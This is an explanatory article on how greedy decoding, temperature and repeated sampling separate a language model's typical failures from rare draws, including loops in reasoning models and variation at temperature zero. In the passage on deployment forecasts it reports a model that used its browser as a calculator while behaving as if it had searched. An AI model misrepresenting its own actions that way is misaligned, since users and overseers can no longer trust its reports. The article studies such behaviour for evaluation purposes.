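# Using greedy decoding, temperature and repeated sampling to tell a language model's typical failures from rare draws

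## What does it mean for a failure to be typical of a model or a rare draw?

A large language model assigns a probability to every possible continuation of a text. Software around the model then picks one, usually with the help of random numbers, so the same question can get different answers. When an answer is bad, the people who run the system need to know whether the model usually answers that way or does so only now and then. They can investigate with a decoding intervention, which means changing how the software picks text, while keeping the model and the prompt (the text the model receives) the same, and observing what happens to the failure. They can always take the most likely piece of text, turn the randomness up or down, or ask the same question many times and count the bad answers.

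Suppose an online shop uses a language model as its support assistant. A customer asks how long she has to return a pair of shoes, and the model tells her 90 days, when the shop's limit is 30. The developer has only the log of this one conversation. The developer can tell from it that the model, as the shop runs it, can give this wrong answer, but not whether it does so for half of the customers who ask this question or for one in a hundred thousand.

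### From next-token probabilities to a reply

Language models handle text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words, from a fixed vocabulary of some tens of thousands. At each step the model computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary, given the prompt and whatever text it has already produced. The chain rule of probability multiplies these next-token probabilities into the probability of a whole output. For a prompt x and an output of n tokens y₁ to yₙ:

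P(y₁, …, yₙ | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

If "Returns" has probability 0.5 as the first token, "within" has 0.4 after it, and "90" has 0.1 after that, then the output begins "Returns within 90" with probability 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.02. The probabilities of all possible outputs for a fixed prompt make up the model's output distribution. Any particular wording is very unlikely. A reply of 100 tokens, each with probability 0.9, has a probability of about 1 in 38,000, so the developer should ask about kinds of reply rather than exact texts.

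Decoding is the rule that turns next-token probabilities into text. Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, splits each decoding step into two parts. The software may first reshape the probabilities, and it then draws one token from the result. Without reshaping, the finished text is an exact draw from the output distribution. Greedy decoding always takes the most likely token instead of drawing one.

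The commonest way to reshape is temperature. The software raises each token's probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

new pᵢ = pᵢ^(1/T) / (p₁^(1/T) + p₂^(1/T) + …)

Suppose only three tokens can follow "Returns within": "30" with probability 0.6, "14" with 0.3 and "90" with 0.1. At T = 0.5 the exponent is 2, so we square the probabilities to get 0.36, 0.09 and 0.01. Dividing each square by their sum, 0.46, gives the first column below.

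| Next token | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.783 | 0.600 | 0.473 |
| 14 | 0.196 | 0.300 | 0.334 |
| 90 | 0.022 | 0.100 | 0.193 |

A temperature of 1 leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. Lower temperatures give more probability to the most likely token, and as the temperature approaches 0, sampling becomes greedy decoding, which is why people call greedy decoding "temperature 0". No temperature above 0 reduces a token's probability to zero.

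Top-p sampling, which *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019) introduced as "nucleus sampling", keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a threshold p, and sets the probability of every other token to zero. In the example, top-p sampling with p = 0.85 keeps "30" and "14", rescales their probabilities to 0.667 and 0.333, and never produces "90" at that step.

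The argument for cutting off the tail is that small chances of error accumulate over a long text. Aboulalaâ calculates that if implausible tokens have a combined probability of 3% at every step, a 500-token text will almost certainly contain at least one of them, and everything after it builds on the mistake.

The output users see therefore depends on both the model and the decoding rule, and *MAUVE Scores for Generative Models* (Pillutla, Liu and colleagues, 2023) includes both in its definition of a text generator. A failure rate needs a reference setting, which is the decoding setting people use the model with. For the shop, this might be temperature 0.7 with top-p at 0.95.

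A failure rate measured under test conditions can be far from the rate in real use. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took real ChatGPT conversations, had OpenAI's GPT-5.4 write the next reply, and used the results to forecast how often it would misbehave in real use. They forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies of "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search, but the measured rate was 35.2. They attribute most of the gap to differences between the test and production environments, and mainly suspect a difference in how the two sampled text.

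### Failure rate, modal failures and tail failures

The failure rate is the probability that one output for a given prompt, drawn at the reference setting, shows the failure. In symbols, let F(y) be 1 if output y shows the failure and 0 if it does not. The rate is then the sum over all possible outputs:

r = Σ P_ref(y | x) × F(y)

where P_ref is the output distribution after the reference setting has reshaped it. Other authors use the same quantity under other names. It is the "elicitation probability" of Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, and the "query-risk" of Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. Jones and colleagues point out why a single log is such thin evidence: one output gives only a yes or a no, while the probability behind it can lie anywhere between 0 and 1.

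The definition is for a fixed prompt, but published rates are often averaged over many prompts. For GPT-5.2, Williams and colleagues report 267.7 replies with fabricated facts per 100,000, or about one in 370, across the prompts of many users. That average would be the same whether every prompt had a one in 370 chance of failing or one prompt in 370 failed every time and the rest never failed. Resampling one prompt can distinguish these two cases.

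Studies of rare failures differ in the same way. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, estimate how often randomly generated prompts cause runaway or repetitive responses. They use greedy decoding throughout, so each prompt has one response and only the choice of prompt is random. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) instead fixes the input to isolate the rare outputs.

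Now suppose three versions of the shop's assistant, with invented rates for the question about the shoes:

| Kind of reply | Version A | Version B | Version C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct rule (30 days) | 35% | 75% | 97.8% |
| Refers the customer to staff | 20% | 5% | 2% |
| Invented rule (90 days) | 45% | 20% | 0.2% |

In version A, the invented rule is a modal failure because it is more common than any other kind of reply, although it appears in less than half of replies. The text that greedy decoding produces may not belong to this most common kind. In version C, the invented rule is a tail failure, with a low but nonzero rate. In version B it is neither, because one customer in five gets the wrong rule, which is too often for a tail failure, but the correct answer is much more common. Versions A and B both have a distributional failure, which means the failure has a substantial rate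 and recurs across draws.

Whether a failure is "modal" also depends on how the investigator sorts the replies. If the investigator splits version B's correct answers into five groups of 15% each, by wording or by the extra advice they contain, the invented rule becomes the largest group at 20%, even though the assistant hasn't changed. The failure's rate stays the same however the correct answers are grouped, so investigators should always report it alongside the label.

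What the developer can infer from the one log depends on how she got it. If she picked a single conversation at random and found the invented rule in it, she has good reason to suspect a common failure, because that outcome is 225 times as probable under version A as under version C. If she got the log because a customer complained, after 5,000 customers had asked the same question, it barely helps her tell the versions apart, because even version C would have produced about ten such replies by then.

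### Why a tail failure still belongs to the model

A one-in-500 reply depends on the model as well as on chance. Sampling noise, the variation between outputs that comes from random draws, explains why this customer got the invented rule and the next one did not, but not why the rule had any appreciable probability. Aboulalaâ compares the draw to a dart thrown at a line on which each token has a stretch as long as its probability. The model and the decoding rule set the lengths of the stretches, and the throw adds no information about language.

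It is more useful to ask how probable a failure is than whether a model can produce it. The standard formula for next-token probabilities gives every token a probability above zero, so at temperature 1 without truncation, every model can produce every possible text, including every possible failure. Customers might encounter a failure with a rate of one in 500, but they will never encounter one with a rate of one in 10³⁰.

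Training can make a typical failure rare without eliminating it. Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) write in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* that undesirable outputs are often frequent in a freshly trained model, and that later training pushes them towards the tails of the distribution. They offer this as background, and their own experiments use a small model that writes children's stories. Angell and colleagues provide more direct evidence. They sampled safety-trained models repeatedly and found harmful replies to some requests only after thousands of attempts.

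### Four reasons why two runs can differ

The developer has to know what caused a difference between two runs before she can interpret it. If she runs her test on two different days and the assistant passes once and fails once, the cause may be random draws, numerical variation, judge error or a changed prompt.

Outputs are ordinarily random draws. If the failure rate is r, the pass-or-fail score of a single output has variance r(1 − r), which is 0.16 for version B and about 0.002 for version C. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) separates this variance, which remains when the question stays the same, from the variance that arises because some questions are harder than others. A failure rate calculated from a few draws also has estimation error, which shrinks with more draws.

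Numerical variation comes from rounding in the hardware and software. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) lists rounding errors, hardware configuration and batch size (how many requests the server processes together) as known reasons why outputs differ even at temperature 0, where tokens aren't drawn at random.

Judge error is a mistake by the person or model that labels outputs as failures. For example, the shop may give members 90 days without the labeller knowing it. Judges can also be inconsistent, though even a consistent judge can be wrong every time. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) had four language models judge identical texts ten times at temperature 0, and between 0.13% and 9.7% of verdicts flipped, depending on the judge. Most of these verdicts compared two answers, so the figures may not carry over to pass-or-fail labels.

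When a failure is rare, even a good judge can produce mostly false flags. A judge that catches every invented rule but wrongly flags 1% of sound replies will flag about 1.2% of all replies in version C, and five in six of those flags will be false.

In some tests, scores vary more between fresh responses than between repeated judgments of the same response. The *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026) used a panel of three judge models to score three AI systems, and found that drawing fresh responses contributed 1.6 to 3.1 times as much variance as judging them again. The judges on this panel agreed closely, and a single erratic judge would change that ratio.

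A prompt can change without the user noticing, because some systems insert the current date without showing it. Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *Dating the Model*, tested GPT-5.1 at temperature 0 on seven consecutive days. Two runs on the same day always gave identical scores, but the score on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, varied by up to 4% between days. On an open model, Llama 3.1 8B, they compared the effect of the date with two numerical causes of variation, batch size and type of graphics processor. Accuracy on a multiple-choice test had a relative spread of 0.78% across dates, 0.61% across batch sizes and 0.48% across processor types. These differences are modest and come from one model on one test, but they are enough to make the hidden date a plausible cause when scores differ between days.

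Rewording a prompt can greatly change how often a model fails. Angell and colleagues had another model paraphrase harmful requests, 25 times each, without trying to trick the target model. For a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, they estimated that Microsoft's Phi-4 model would give a harmful answer about once in a million draws, but 19% of the time for the worst of the 25 paraphrases. Strictly speaking, each paraphrase is a different prompt with its own output distribution and failure rate, so this difference is not variation within a single distribution.

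More draws reduce only some of this. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) formally separates the variation from repeated runs and prompt wordings, which averaging shrinks, from the effects of the chosen temperature, model and scoring method, which remain however long the test runs. The developer can separate the causes by changing one thing at a time. She can have the judge label Monday's saved reply again, compare the complete prompts from the two days, including hidden lines, and repeat the run at temperature 0. If the two replies differ but the judge repeats its label, the prompts match and greedy runs agree with one another, random draws are the likely explanation.

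### What the diagnosis changes

Fixing a modal failure means changing the model or the prompt. In version A, the developer might put the shop's actual returns policy into the prompt or train the model further. Stricter decoding would probably make the failure more common. If the shop's true limit were 14 days, "30", the most likely of the three tokens above, would be wrong, and lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 would raise its probability from 60% to 78%. The same change helps when the error is "90", because it cuts that token's probability from 10% to about 2%. Top-p sampling can remove "90" from that position entirely.

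Filtering follows a similar pattern. Suppose a filter stops nine in ten invented rules and passes those customers to a member of staff. In version C, it would lower the rate from 0.2% to 0.02% and send very few customers to staff. In version A, it would block about 40% of all replies and still leave 4.5% of customers with a false promise.

At 5,000 such questions a day, the remaining 0.02% still produces an average of one invented rule a day. A failure with rate r occurs on average r × n times in n uses, and the chance of seeing it at least once is 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ. Angell and colleagues consider a one-in-a-million failure in a service that answers a million queries a day. The service would average one such failure a day, with a 63% chance of at least one on any given day. Tests before release usually involve far fewer queries. Williams and colleagues, who analysed about 1.3 million conversations,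 note that even simulating a million conversations would probably miss a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million.

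## Does greedy decoding show what the model is most likely to do?

If the shop's developer puts the customer's question to the assistant at temperature 0, the reply may not be its usual answer. Greedy decoding takes the most likely token at every step. *From Decoding to Meta-Generation* (2024), a survey of decoding methods, presents this as arguably the simplest way to approximate the most likely output. But the approximation can fail within two tokens, and even the true most likely text can be very unlike what the model usually writes.

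### Two small trees

Suppose a model's first token is A with probability 0.6 or B with probability 0.4. Four endings are equally likely after A, and only one ending can follow B.

| Text | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| A, then one of its four endings | 0.6 × 0.25 | 0.15 each |
| B, then its only ending | 0.4 × 1 | 0.40 |

Greedy decoding takes A, because 0.6 is more than 0.4, and produces a text with probability 0.15. The modal string, the single most likely output, starts with B. Aboulalaâ explains that choosing the largest factor at each step does not, in general, give the largest product. Greedy decoding also never goes back to change a token, as *Large Language Models* (2026) emphasises, so it misses a good continuation that follows a less likely first token.

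Whether missing the modal string matters to the developer depends on whether the four texts that start with A give the same answer. If they are four wordings of one answer, that answer has a total probability of 0.60, so greedy decoding has found the modal behaviour (the kind of response with the largest total probability) even though it missed the modal string. If they give four different answers, the modal behaviour is the answer that starts with B, at 0.40, and the model gives the greedy reply only 15% of the time.

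Greedy decoding can find the most likely reply and still not show what the model is most likely to do, because several less likely replies can amount to the same behaviour. Suppose a customer asks a shop's AI assistant whether he can return shoes he has worn outdoors, which the shop doesn't allow. The reply starts with "Yes" (probability 0.40), "No" (0.35) or "Not" (0.25), as in "Not once you've worn them outside", and each opening has only one continuation. Greedy decoding produces the "Yes" reply. This is the most likely single reply, so a better search wouldn't change the result. But the "No" and "Not" replies both refuse the return, so the assistant refuses 60% of the time. A developer who took the greedy reply as typical would think the assistant usually gets this question wrong, when it does so 40% of the time. If the shop did accept worn shoes, the greedy reply would be correct, but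 60% of customers would get the wrong answer.

Greedy decoding compares single tokens and never adds up the tokens that lead to the same answer. An answer that people can word in many ways therefore loses to one with a single standard wording, even if the model gives the varied answer more often. (All these figures are for temperature 1, and other temperatures change them.)

### Why the most likely text can be a bad example

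A more thorough search, such as beam search, would find B in the A/B tree. Beam search keeps several of the most likely partial texts at each step instead of one, and here two are enough. In practice, though, searching harder for the most likely string has often produced worse text.

In 2019, *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* reported that beam search made GPT-2, then a leading language model, repeat itself. Asked to continue a news story about unicorns, GPT-2 wrote the name of a Mexican university over and over. When the researchers had beam search keep 64 or more partial texts at each step, both versions of GPT-2 they tested tended to stop immediately, without writing anything.

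Stahlberg and Byrne found that the most likely output is often empty in machine translation too. In *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors* (2019), they used an exact search to find the most likely translation of each sentence. Adding a token can never raise a text's probability, so the search could abandon any partial translation that was already less likely than the best complete one found so far. Beam search had missed the most likely translation for more than half of the sentences, which often helped because it avoided an empty output.

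It is tempting to blame such results on badly trained models. Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023), in *MAP's not dead yet*, show that a perfectly trained model can have the same problem. Imagine N good texts, all equally likely, and training data in which a fraction ε of the examples contain one of 10 bad texts instead. A model that learns this data exactly gives each good text a probability of (1 − ε)/N and each bad text ε/10. A bad text is then the modal string whenever

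ε > 10 / (N + 10)

For a short sentence with 20 good translations, more than a third of the data would have to be bad before a bad translation became the most likely single output. For the abstract of a scientific paper, which an author could write in perhaps 2¹⁰⁰ ways, the threshold is about 8 × 10⁻³⁰. If one example in a trillion is bad, a bad text is by far the most likely single output, yet it is an extreme tail failure, because someone sampling from the model would see a bad text only once in a trillion draws.

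Yoshida and colleagues then searched for the modal strings of three models with 7 billion parameters, using 1,000 instructions. LLaMA, a general model not trained to follow instructions, had an empty modal string for 70.7% of the instructions. The figure was 16% for Alpaca and 7.7% for Guanaco, two versions of LLaMA that were trained to follow instructions. For another 46 instructions, Alpaca's modal string was a placeholder meaning "no output".

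The empty modal strings mostly came from open-ended requests. When LLaMA's modal string contained text, the instruction was usually a factual question with one answer. Empty modal strings were also more common when the expected answer was long, although the probability of an empty output did not rise with length. Longer answers have more possible wordings, so each gets a smaller share of the probability.

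Checking only the modal string can also make a model look better than it is. Yoshida and colleagues imagine a model that writes 100-word stories and misspells each word with probability 0.1. Any correctly spelled word is more likely than a misspelling of it, so the modal string has no mistakes, and neither does the greedy output if each decoding step picks a whole word. But stories sampled from the model contain ten mistakes on average, and only about one in 38,000 (0.9¹⁰⁰) has none.

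Eikema and Aziz (2020), in *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, conclude that the most likely outputs of the translation models they studied together have so little probability that the single most likely one is "essentially arbitrary". They also found that samples from the models reproduced various statistics of real translations well, while beam search strayed from them. Replacing greedy decoding with a better search for the most likely output may therefore give an even worse guide to typical behaviour.

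### Reasoning models that loop

Greedy decoding can make a failure look common when users rarely see it. The clearest example is reasoning models, which write out long workings before they answer. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) gave nine open reasoning models problems from AIME, an American high-school mathematics contest. They collected 20 responses per problem at each of six temperatures from 0 to 1, and counted a response as looping if it contained the same 30-gram (a run of 30 consecutive words or tokens) at least 20 times. The table shows six of the models.

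| Model | Responses that loop at temperature 0 |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | 76% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 7B | 49% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 32B | 37% |
| OpenThinker3 1.5B | 30% |
| OpenThinker3 7B | 10% |
| QwQ-32B | 4% |

Looping became rarer as the temperature rose and largely disappeared at the higher settings. Most developers of these models recommend a temperature high enough to avoid it. Someone who tested the smallest Qwen model only at temperature 0 would find looping in three out of four responses and call it a modal failure, but people using the recommended temperature would seldom see it.

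Arthur (2026), in *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning*, ran into the same problem with DeepSeek-R1, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-32B on 160 questions about everyday situations. Some greedy runs fell into long loops. For GPT-OSS-20B, the standard deviation of the number of reasoning tokens was 2,801 under greedy decoding and 224 at the recommended temperature. Arthur averaged 25 sampled runs per question, but that explains only part of the difference, because averaging 25 independent runs can shrink a standard deviation at most fivefold, and the sampled one was more than twelve times smaller.

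Pipis and colleagues trace the loops to errors in what the models learned. OpenThinker3 1.5B trained on text written by QwQ-32B. Had it learned its teacher's probabilities perfectly, it would loop as rarely as its teacher does, in 4% of greedy responses instead of 30%. Harder problems also caused more loops: the same small model looped on 51% of its attempts at hard problems and 13% at easy ones. (The Phi-4 reasoning models were an exception. They often solved an easy problem and then got stuck while presenting the answer.)

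To see how a learning error becomes a loop, the researchers built a puzzle in which they knew the correct probabilities. A start point leads to a junction, where five paths branch off to five end points, one of which is the goal. The model sees a list of the connections and must write out a walk to the goal. In the training examples, the walk moves one step closer to the goal with probability 0.7 and jumps back to the start with probability 0.3. With greedy decoding, a model that had learned these probabilities perfectly would always step forward and never loop.

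The only hard part of this puzzle to learn is choosing which of the five paths at the junction ends at the goal. A model that can't tell the paths apart minimizes its training loss by splitting the 0.7 evenly, which gives each path 0.14. The jump back to the start is easy to learn, so it keeps its 0.3 and becomes the most likely single move. Greedy decoding therefore jumps back every time it reaches the junction and repeats the same loop. It makes the same mistake as in the yes/no tree, because moving forward has a total probability of 0.70 but is divided among five tokens. A model that samples at temperature 1 with these probabilities moves forward on 70% of its visits to the junction.

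More generally, if the easy move appears in the training data with probability p, and the learner cannot tell the correct hard move from n − 1 others, it gives each of those n moves probability (1 − p)/n. Greedy decoding picks the easy move whenever p is larger than (1 − p)/n, so as n grows, a smaller p is enough. Pipis and colleagues prove this for a learner that can't distinguish the hard moves at all, and suggest that a milder version of the effect occurs in real models.

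The researchers then trained a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, with about 85 million parameters. Unlike the idealised learner's input, its input included the whole walk so far. Some of its walks escaped, but greedy decoding reached the goal only 5.48% of the time, whereas picking a path at random would succeed 20% of the time. A higher temperature made the loops much shorter but raised accuracy only to about 20%, because the model had not learned which path to take.

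In another version, the training walks sometimes tried a wrong path and started again, so the model learned to do this too. At temperature 1, its accuracy reached 72.25%, against nearly 100% for a perfect learner with the same length limit, and its walks averaged 67.4 steps, against 24.6. Randomness got the model away from the junction, but the model still gave the correct path too little probability and needed many more attempts. The researchers therefore call temperature a stopgap.

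Small errors in the learned probabilities can also cause loops. In a second experiment, the training walks took one of the five paths at random, so a perfect learner would give each a probability of 0.2. The trained model was off by only a few hundredths, but it tended to give the same path the highest probability each time it returned to the junction. Under greedy decoding, it visited that path almost 12 times on average and reached the goal in only 44% of walks. At the higher temperatures, accuracy was about 99%, and at temperature 1 the walks were as long as a perfect learner's. Raising the temperature almost fully fixed the problem here because the learned probabilities were already nearly right. An investigator therefore can't use the severity of a greedy failure to judge how far off the model's probabilities are.

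Once a loop begins, it tends to strengthen. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* showed that each repetition of a phrase made GPT-2 more likely to repeat it again. Pipis and colleagues reproduced the effect in their puzzle by making one in every thousand training walks loop endlessly. The probability of jumping back then climbed towards 1 as a loop went on. Greedy decoding may enter a loop when repeating is only slightly more likely than the alternative, and after a few rounds have almost no chance of leaving it.

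A greedy loop can still point to a real weakness. When OpenThinker3 1.5B, the student model, got stuck on one AIME problem, the researchers cut its text just before the final loop and sampled 50 continuations from the student and 50 from its teacher at temperature 0.7. GPT-5, as judge, found a useful insight in one of the student's continuations and 34 of the teacher's. At temperature 1, the counts were 8 and 32. Greedy decoding was mostly responsible for the loop, but the student was still unlikely to make progress when sampled. This is a single problem, and the researchers acknowledge that their puzzle leaves out much of real reasoning.

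*Towards Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Test-Time Computing* (2025) proves a similar effect in a different toy problem, where a model must recover the coefficients of a linear equation from a few examples. Greedy decoding often cycles between wrong answers. With 20 coefficients, its chance of being at the right answer is at most about 10%, while repeated sampling with a majority vote succeeds almost every time given enough steps.

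### Testing whether random draws cause a failure

Greedy decoding is more useful for finding out whether a known failure depends on random draws. Borodin, Kudryavtsev and colleagues used it this way in *Repetition, Not Length* (2026), a study of text-to-speech models. Many of these models generate audio as a sequence of tokens, so the same decoding rules apply.

Text-to-speech models often lose count when a sentence repeats a word many times, as in "The dog was very very very very very very big". Borodin and colleagues paired every such sentence with a control of the same length, in which different words ("quite", "really", "truly") replaced the repeated one. A speech recogniser transcribed the audio, and a recording counted as right if it contained the correct number of words. With six or more repetitions, six models at their default settings got 94.3% of the controls right but only 18.2%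 of the repeated sentences.

All of these recordings involved random draws, which might have caused the deficit. An unlucky token could lead the model into errors, and repeated text might be especially vulnerable to this. If so, the deficit should disappear without random draws. The researchers tested this on Qwen3-TTS-0.6B, which belongs to the model family with the most random default settings in the study.

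| Decoding | Repeated sentences exactly right | Controls exactly right | Deficit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled, three runs per sentence | 8.3% | 83.3% | 75.0 points |
| Greedy | 11.1% | 83.3% | 72.2 points |

The deficit barely changed. Each group had 36 sentences, so the 2.8-point difference amounts to one sentence. Random draws did not cause this model's trouble with repeated text.

Borodin and colleagues already knew how often the model failed at its default settings, so they didn't have to treat a greedy output as typical. The controls showed that greedy decoding had not made the model worse in general. Because greedy decoding can also cause loops, they confirmed that no greedy recording had reached the length limit, which would have cut the count short and created a false deficit. They apply the conclusion only to this model and note that sampling could still explain the deficit in the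 other five.

### What a greedy result licenses

If a greedy output shows a failure, the failure doesn't need an unlucky draw, and switching the system to temperature 0 won't remove it. The result also puts a floor under the failure rate. Let g be the greedy text and P(g | x) its probability, which the developer can calculate if the service reports next-token probabilities. Then, with r as the failure rate:

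- if g shows the failure, r ≥ P(g | x)
- if g does not show the failure, r ≤ 1 − P(g | x)

Both bounds hold at temperature 1. They also hold at lower temperatures and with top-p sampling, because these can only increase the probability of the most likely token at each step. If P(g | x) is above 0.5, the greedy text must be the most likely string, and its kind of response must be the most likely behaviour.

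For long outputs these bounds are almost useless. If g were the earlier 100-token reply, a wrong g would mean only that the failure rate is at least one in 38,000, and with a correct g the rate could still be almost 100%.

Greedy decoding is more informative when answers are short. In *Revisiting Greedy Decoding for Visual Question Answering*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) report that about 89% of the answers in one widely used dataset of questions about images are a single token. They show mathematically that greedy decoding is the most accurate choice if the model gives its top answer a high probability and its probabilities match how often it is right. Even then, the greedy error rate can differ from the rate users experience. On questions about charts, the 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL was wrong 16.9% of the time under greedy decoding and 23.9% at temperature 1.

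Suppose the shop's developer repeats the question about the shoes at temperature 0, gets the invented 90-day rule, and calculates that this exact reply has a probability of 0.3. The failure rate must then be at least 30%, which rules out versions B (20%) and C (0.2%) of the assistant. If she instead gets the correct 30-day rule, also with probability 0.3, the failure rate could be anything up to 70%, so all three versions remain possible.

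## Why can the same prompt give different outputs at temperature zero?

The shop's developer may get several different replies when she repeats her question about the shoes at temperature 0, even though greedy decoding involves no random draws. Computers round numbers as they add them, and the rounding depends on how busy the server is, so the probabilities that greedy decoding compares can differ slightly between runs.

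### How other people's requests change a reply

A language model calculates its next-token probabilities by multiplying and adding many numbers. Most services save memory and time by using short number formats. A common one, BF16, keeps only seven binary digits after the leading 1, so it cannot represent any number between 1 and about 1.0078. The longer FP32 format keeps 23.

With so few digits, the order of addition can change the total. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in BF16. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, and adding 1 gives 1.0043, which rounds up to 1.0078. Adding 0.0016 to 1 first gives 1.0016, which rounds down to 1, and adding 0.0027 gives 1.0027, which also rounds down to 1. In FP32, both orders give the same total.

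The order of addition depends on the batch size, the number of requests the server processes together. A graphics processor (GPU) has many cores working in parallel. When there are plenty of requests, each core can add up all the numbers for one request by itself. When there are few, some cores would be idle, so the software splits each sum among several cores and adds their subtotals at the end. This groups the same numbers differently, which may change the rounded total.

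Batch size depends on how many other people are using the server. A user can't see or control this, so to her the change is effectively random.

Usually the most likely token is far enough ahead that rounding makes no difference. But if two tokens are close, rounding can reverse their order. In one pair of runs that Yuan and colleagues compared, a model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in the first run, but 46.64% and 46.65% in the second. Greedy decoding therefore picked "know" in the first run and "have" in the second. Each run then continued from different text, so everything after that point could differ.

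Suppose the shop runs its assistant at temperature 0, and after "Returns within" the model gives "30" a probability of 0.451 and "90" a probability of 0.449. A developer testing it in the evening on a quiet server might get "30" every time. At midday, larger batches might change the output to "90".

### Why parallel processing alone is not the explanation

A common explanation for these differences is incomplete, as Horace He and Thinking Machines Lab (2025) show in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*. According to this explanation, which is close to the one Yuan and colleagues give, a GPU's cores finish in an unpredictable order and the GPU adds their results as they arrive. But He and Thinking Machines Lab multiplied the same two large BF16 matrices on a GPU 1,000 times and got exactly the same result each time, although the calculation was parallel and rounded.

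The calculations that produce a model's text normally don't use the GPU operations that add results in the order they arrive. A server that receives the same requests, grouped in the same way, produces exactly the same outputs. Outputs vary because the mix of requests changes, and this also affects servers that run on CPUs instead of GPUs.

Engineers can fix the problem without giving up parallel processing by making the software add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, a property called batch invariance. Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, did this by rewriting the three kinds of operation in which a model adds up long lists of numbers. One of them is attention, which combines information from earlier tokens. Ordinary software might split 1,000 earlier tokens into four groups of 250 to spread them over four cores, then use a different number of groups under a different load.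 The batch-invariant version always uses groups of 256, with a smaller group for any remainder.

### One thousand greedy runs of one prompt

Thinking Machines Lab measured the effect by giving Qwen3-235B, a large open model, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and generating 1,000 tokens each time. The model produced 80 different texts, and the most common appeared 78 times.

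All 1,000 replies were identical for the first 102 tokens, which included Feynman's date of birth. At the 103rd token, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". With the researchers' batch-invariant software, all 1,000 replies were identical to the end.

Both versions of the birthplace are true, so this first split did no harm. The model's probability of writing "New York City" at temperature 1 is likely much higher than 8 in 1,000, because rounding can only swap tokens whose probabilities are already close. Repeated greedy runs measure how often the server's load changes which of these close tokens is chosen, not the model's failure rate.

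Batch invariance makes the model slower, because the software can no longer choose the fastest method for each batch size. Thinking Machines Lab timed 1,000 replies of about 100 tokens each from a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, on one GPU. Ordinary software took 26 seconds. The first deterministic version took 55 seconds, and a version with faster attention took 42 seconds, 61.5% longer than ordinary software. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of 34.35% for a later implementation.

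### Longer outputs and different hardware

Yuan and colleagues tested four models at temperature 0 on 12 setups, which combined two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and batch sizes of 8, 16 and 32. The table shows how much the results varied between setups on AIME'24, a set of 30 contest problems, when the models ran in BF16. The length column gives each problem's standard deviation, averaged over all 30.

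| Model | Accuracy, standard deviation | Output length, standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (reasoning) | 9.15 points | 9,190 tokens |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B (reasoning) | 4.60 points | 9,349 tokens |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 points | 211 tokens |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 points | 119 tokens |

In FP32, every one of these figures fell to zero or within a hair of it.

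For 12 scores to have a standard deviation of 9.15 points, the best and worst must differ by at least 17 points. But AIME'24 is so small that a single changed answer moves the score by 3.3 points. On MATH500, which has 500 problems, the same model's accuracy had a standard deviation of only 1.04 points, even though more than 90% of its answers differed somewhere in their wording between setups. In FP32, only 2.2% of its answers differed.

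Rounding differences are more likely to change a reasoning model's output because the output is long and the two most likely tokens often have similar probabilities. If each token had a 1 in 1,000 chance of changing, about 10% of 100-token replies would change, but almost every 10,000-token reply would. Greedy loops, which are common in the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, may also contribute to the spread in length, because a rounding difference that pushes a run into or out of a loop could change its length by thousands of tokens.

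Rounding also affects sampled outputs, but it has less effect on averages over many samples. At temperature 0.7, Yuan and colleagues measured the same Qwen model's average accuracy on AIME'24 in six setups. The standard deviation across setups was 1.7 points with 16 samples per problem and 0.4 with 64. They attribute most of this to rounding, but fresh random draws alone could produce a standard deviation of up to 2.3 points with 16 samples and 1.1 with 64. Rounding may therefore have changed which answers came up without changing how often the model was right.

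Yuan and colleagues recommend sampling several times and reporting error bars when resources allow, and using FP32 for any test that relies on a single greedy run. FP32 takes about twice the memory and time of BF16. As a compromise, they propose storing the model in BF16 but calculating in FP32, which uses 34% less memory than running everything in FP32. Fewer than 3.4% of outputs differed between setups with this method.

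### What developers can control in 2026

Developers who run an open model themselves can now remove most numerical variation by using the batch-invariant modes of vLLM or SGLang, two widely used programs for serving models. vLLM's developers had ruled out reproducible results for online services in an earlier guide, *Reproducibility*, because they could hardly control how the server schedules requests. With batch invariance, the schedule no longer affects the result.

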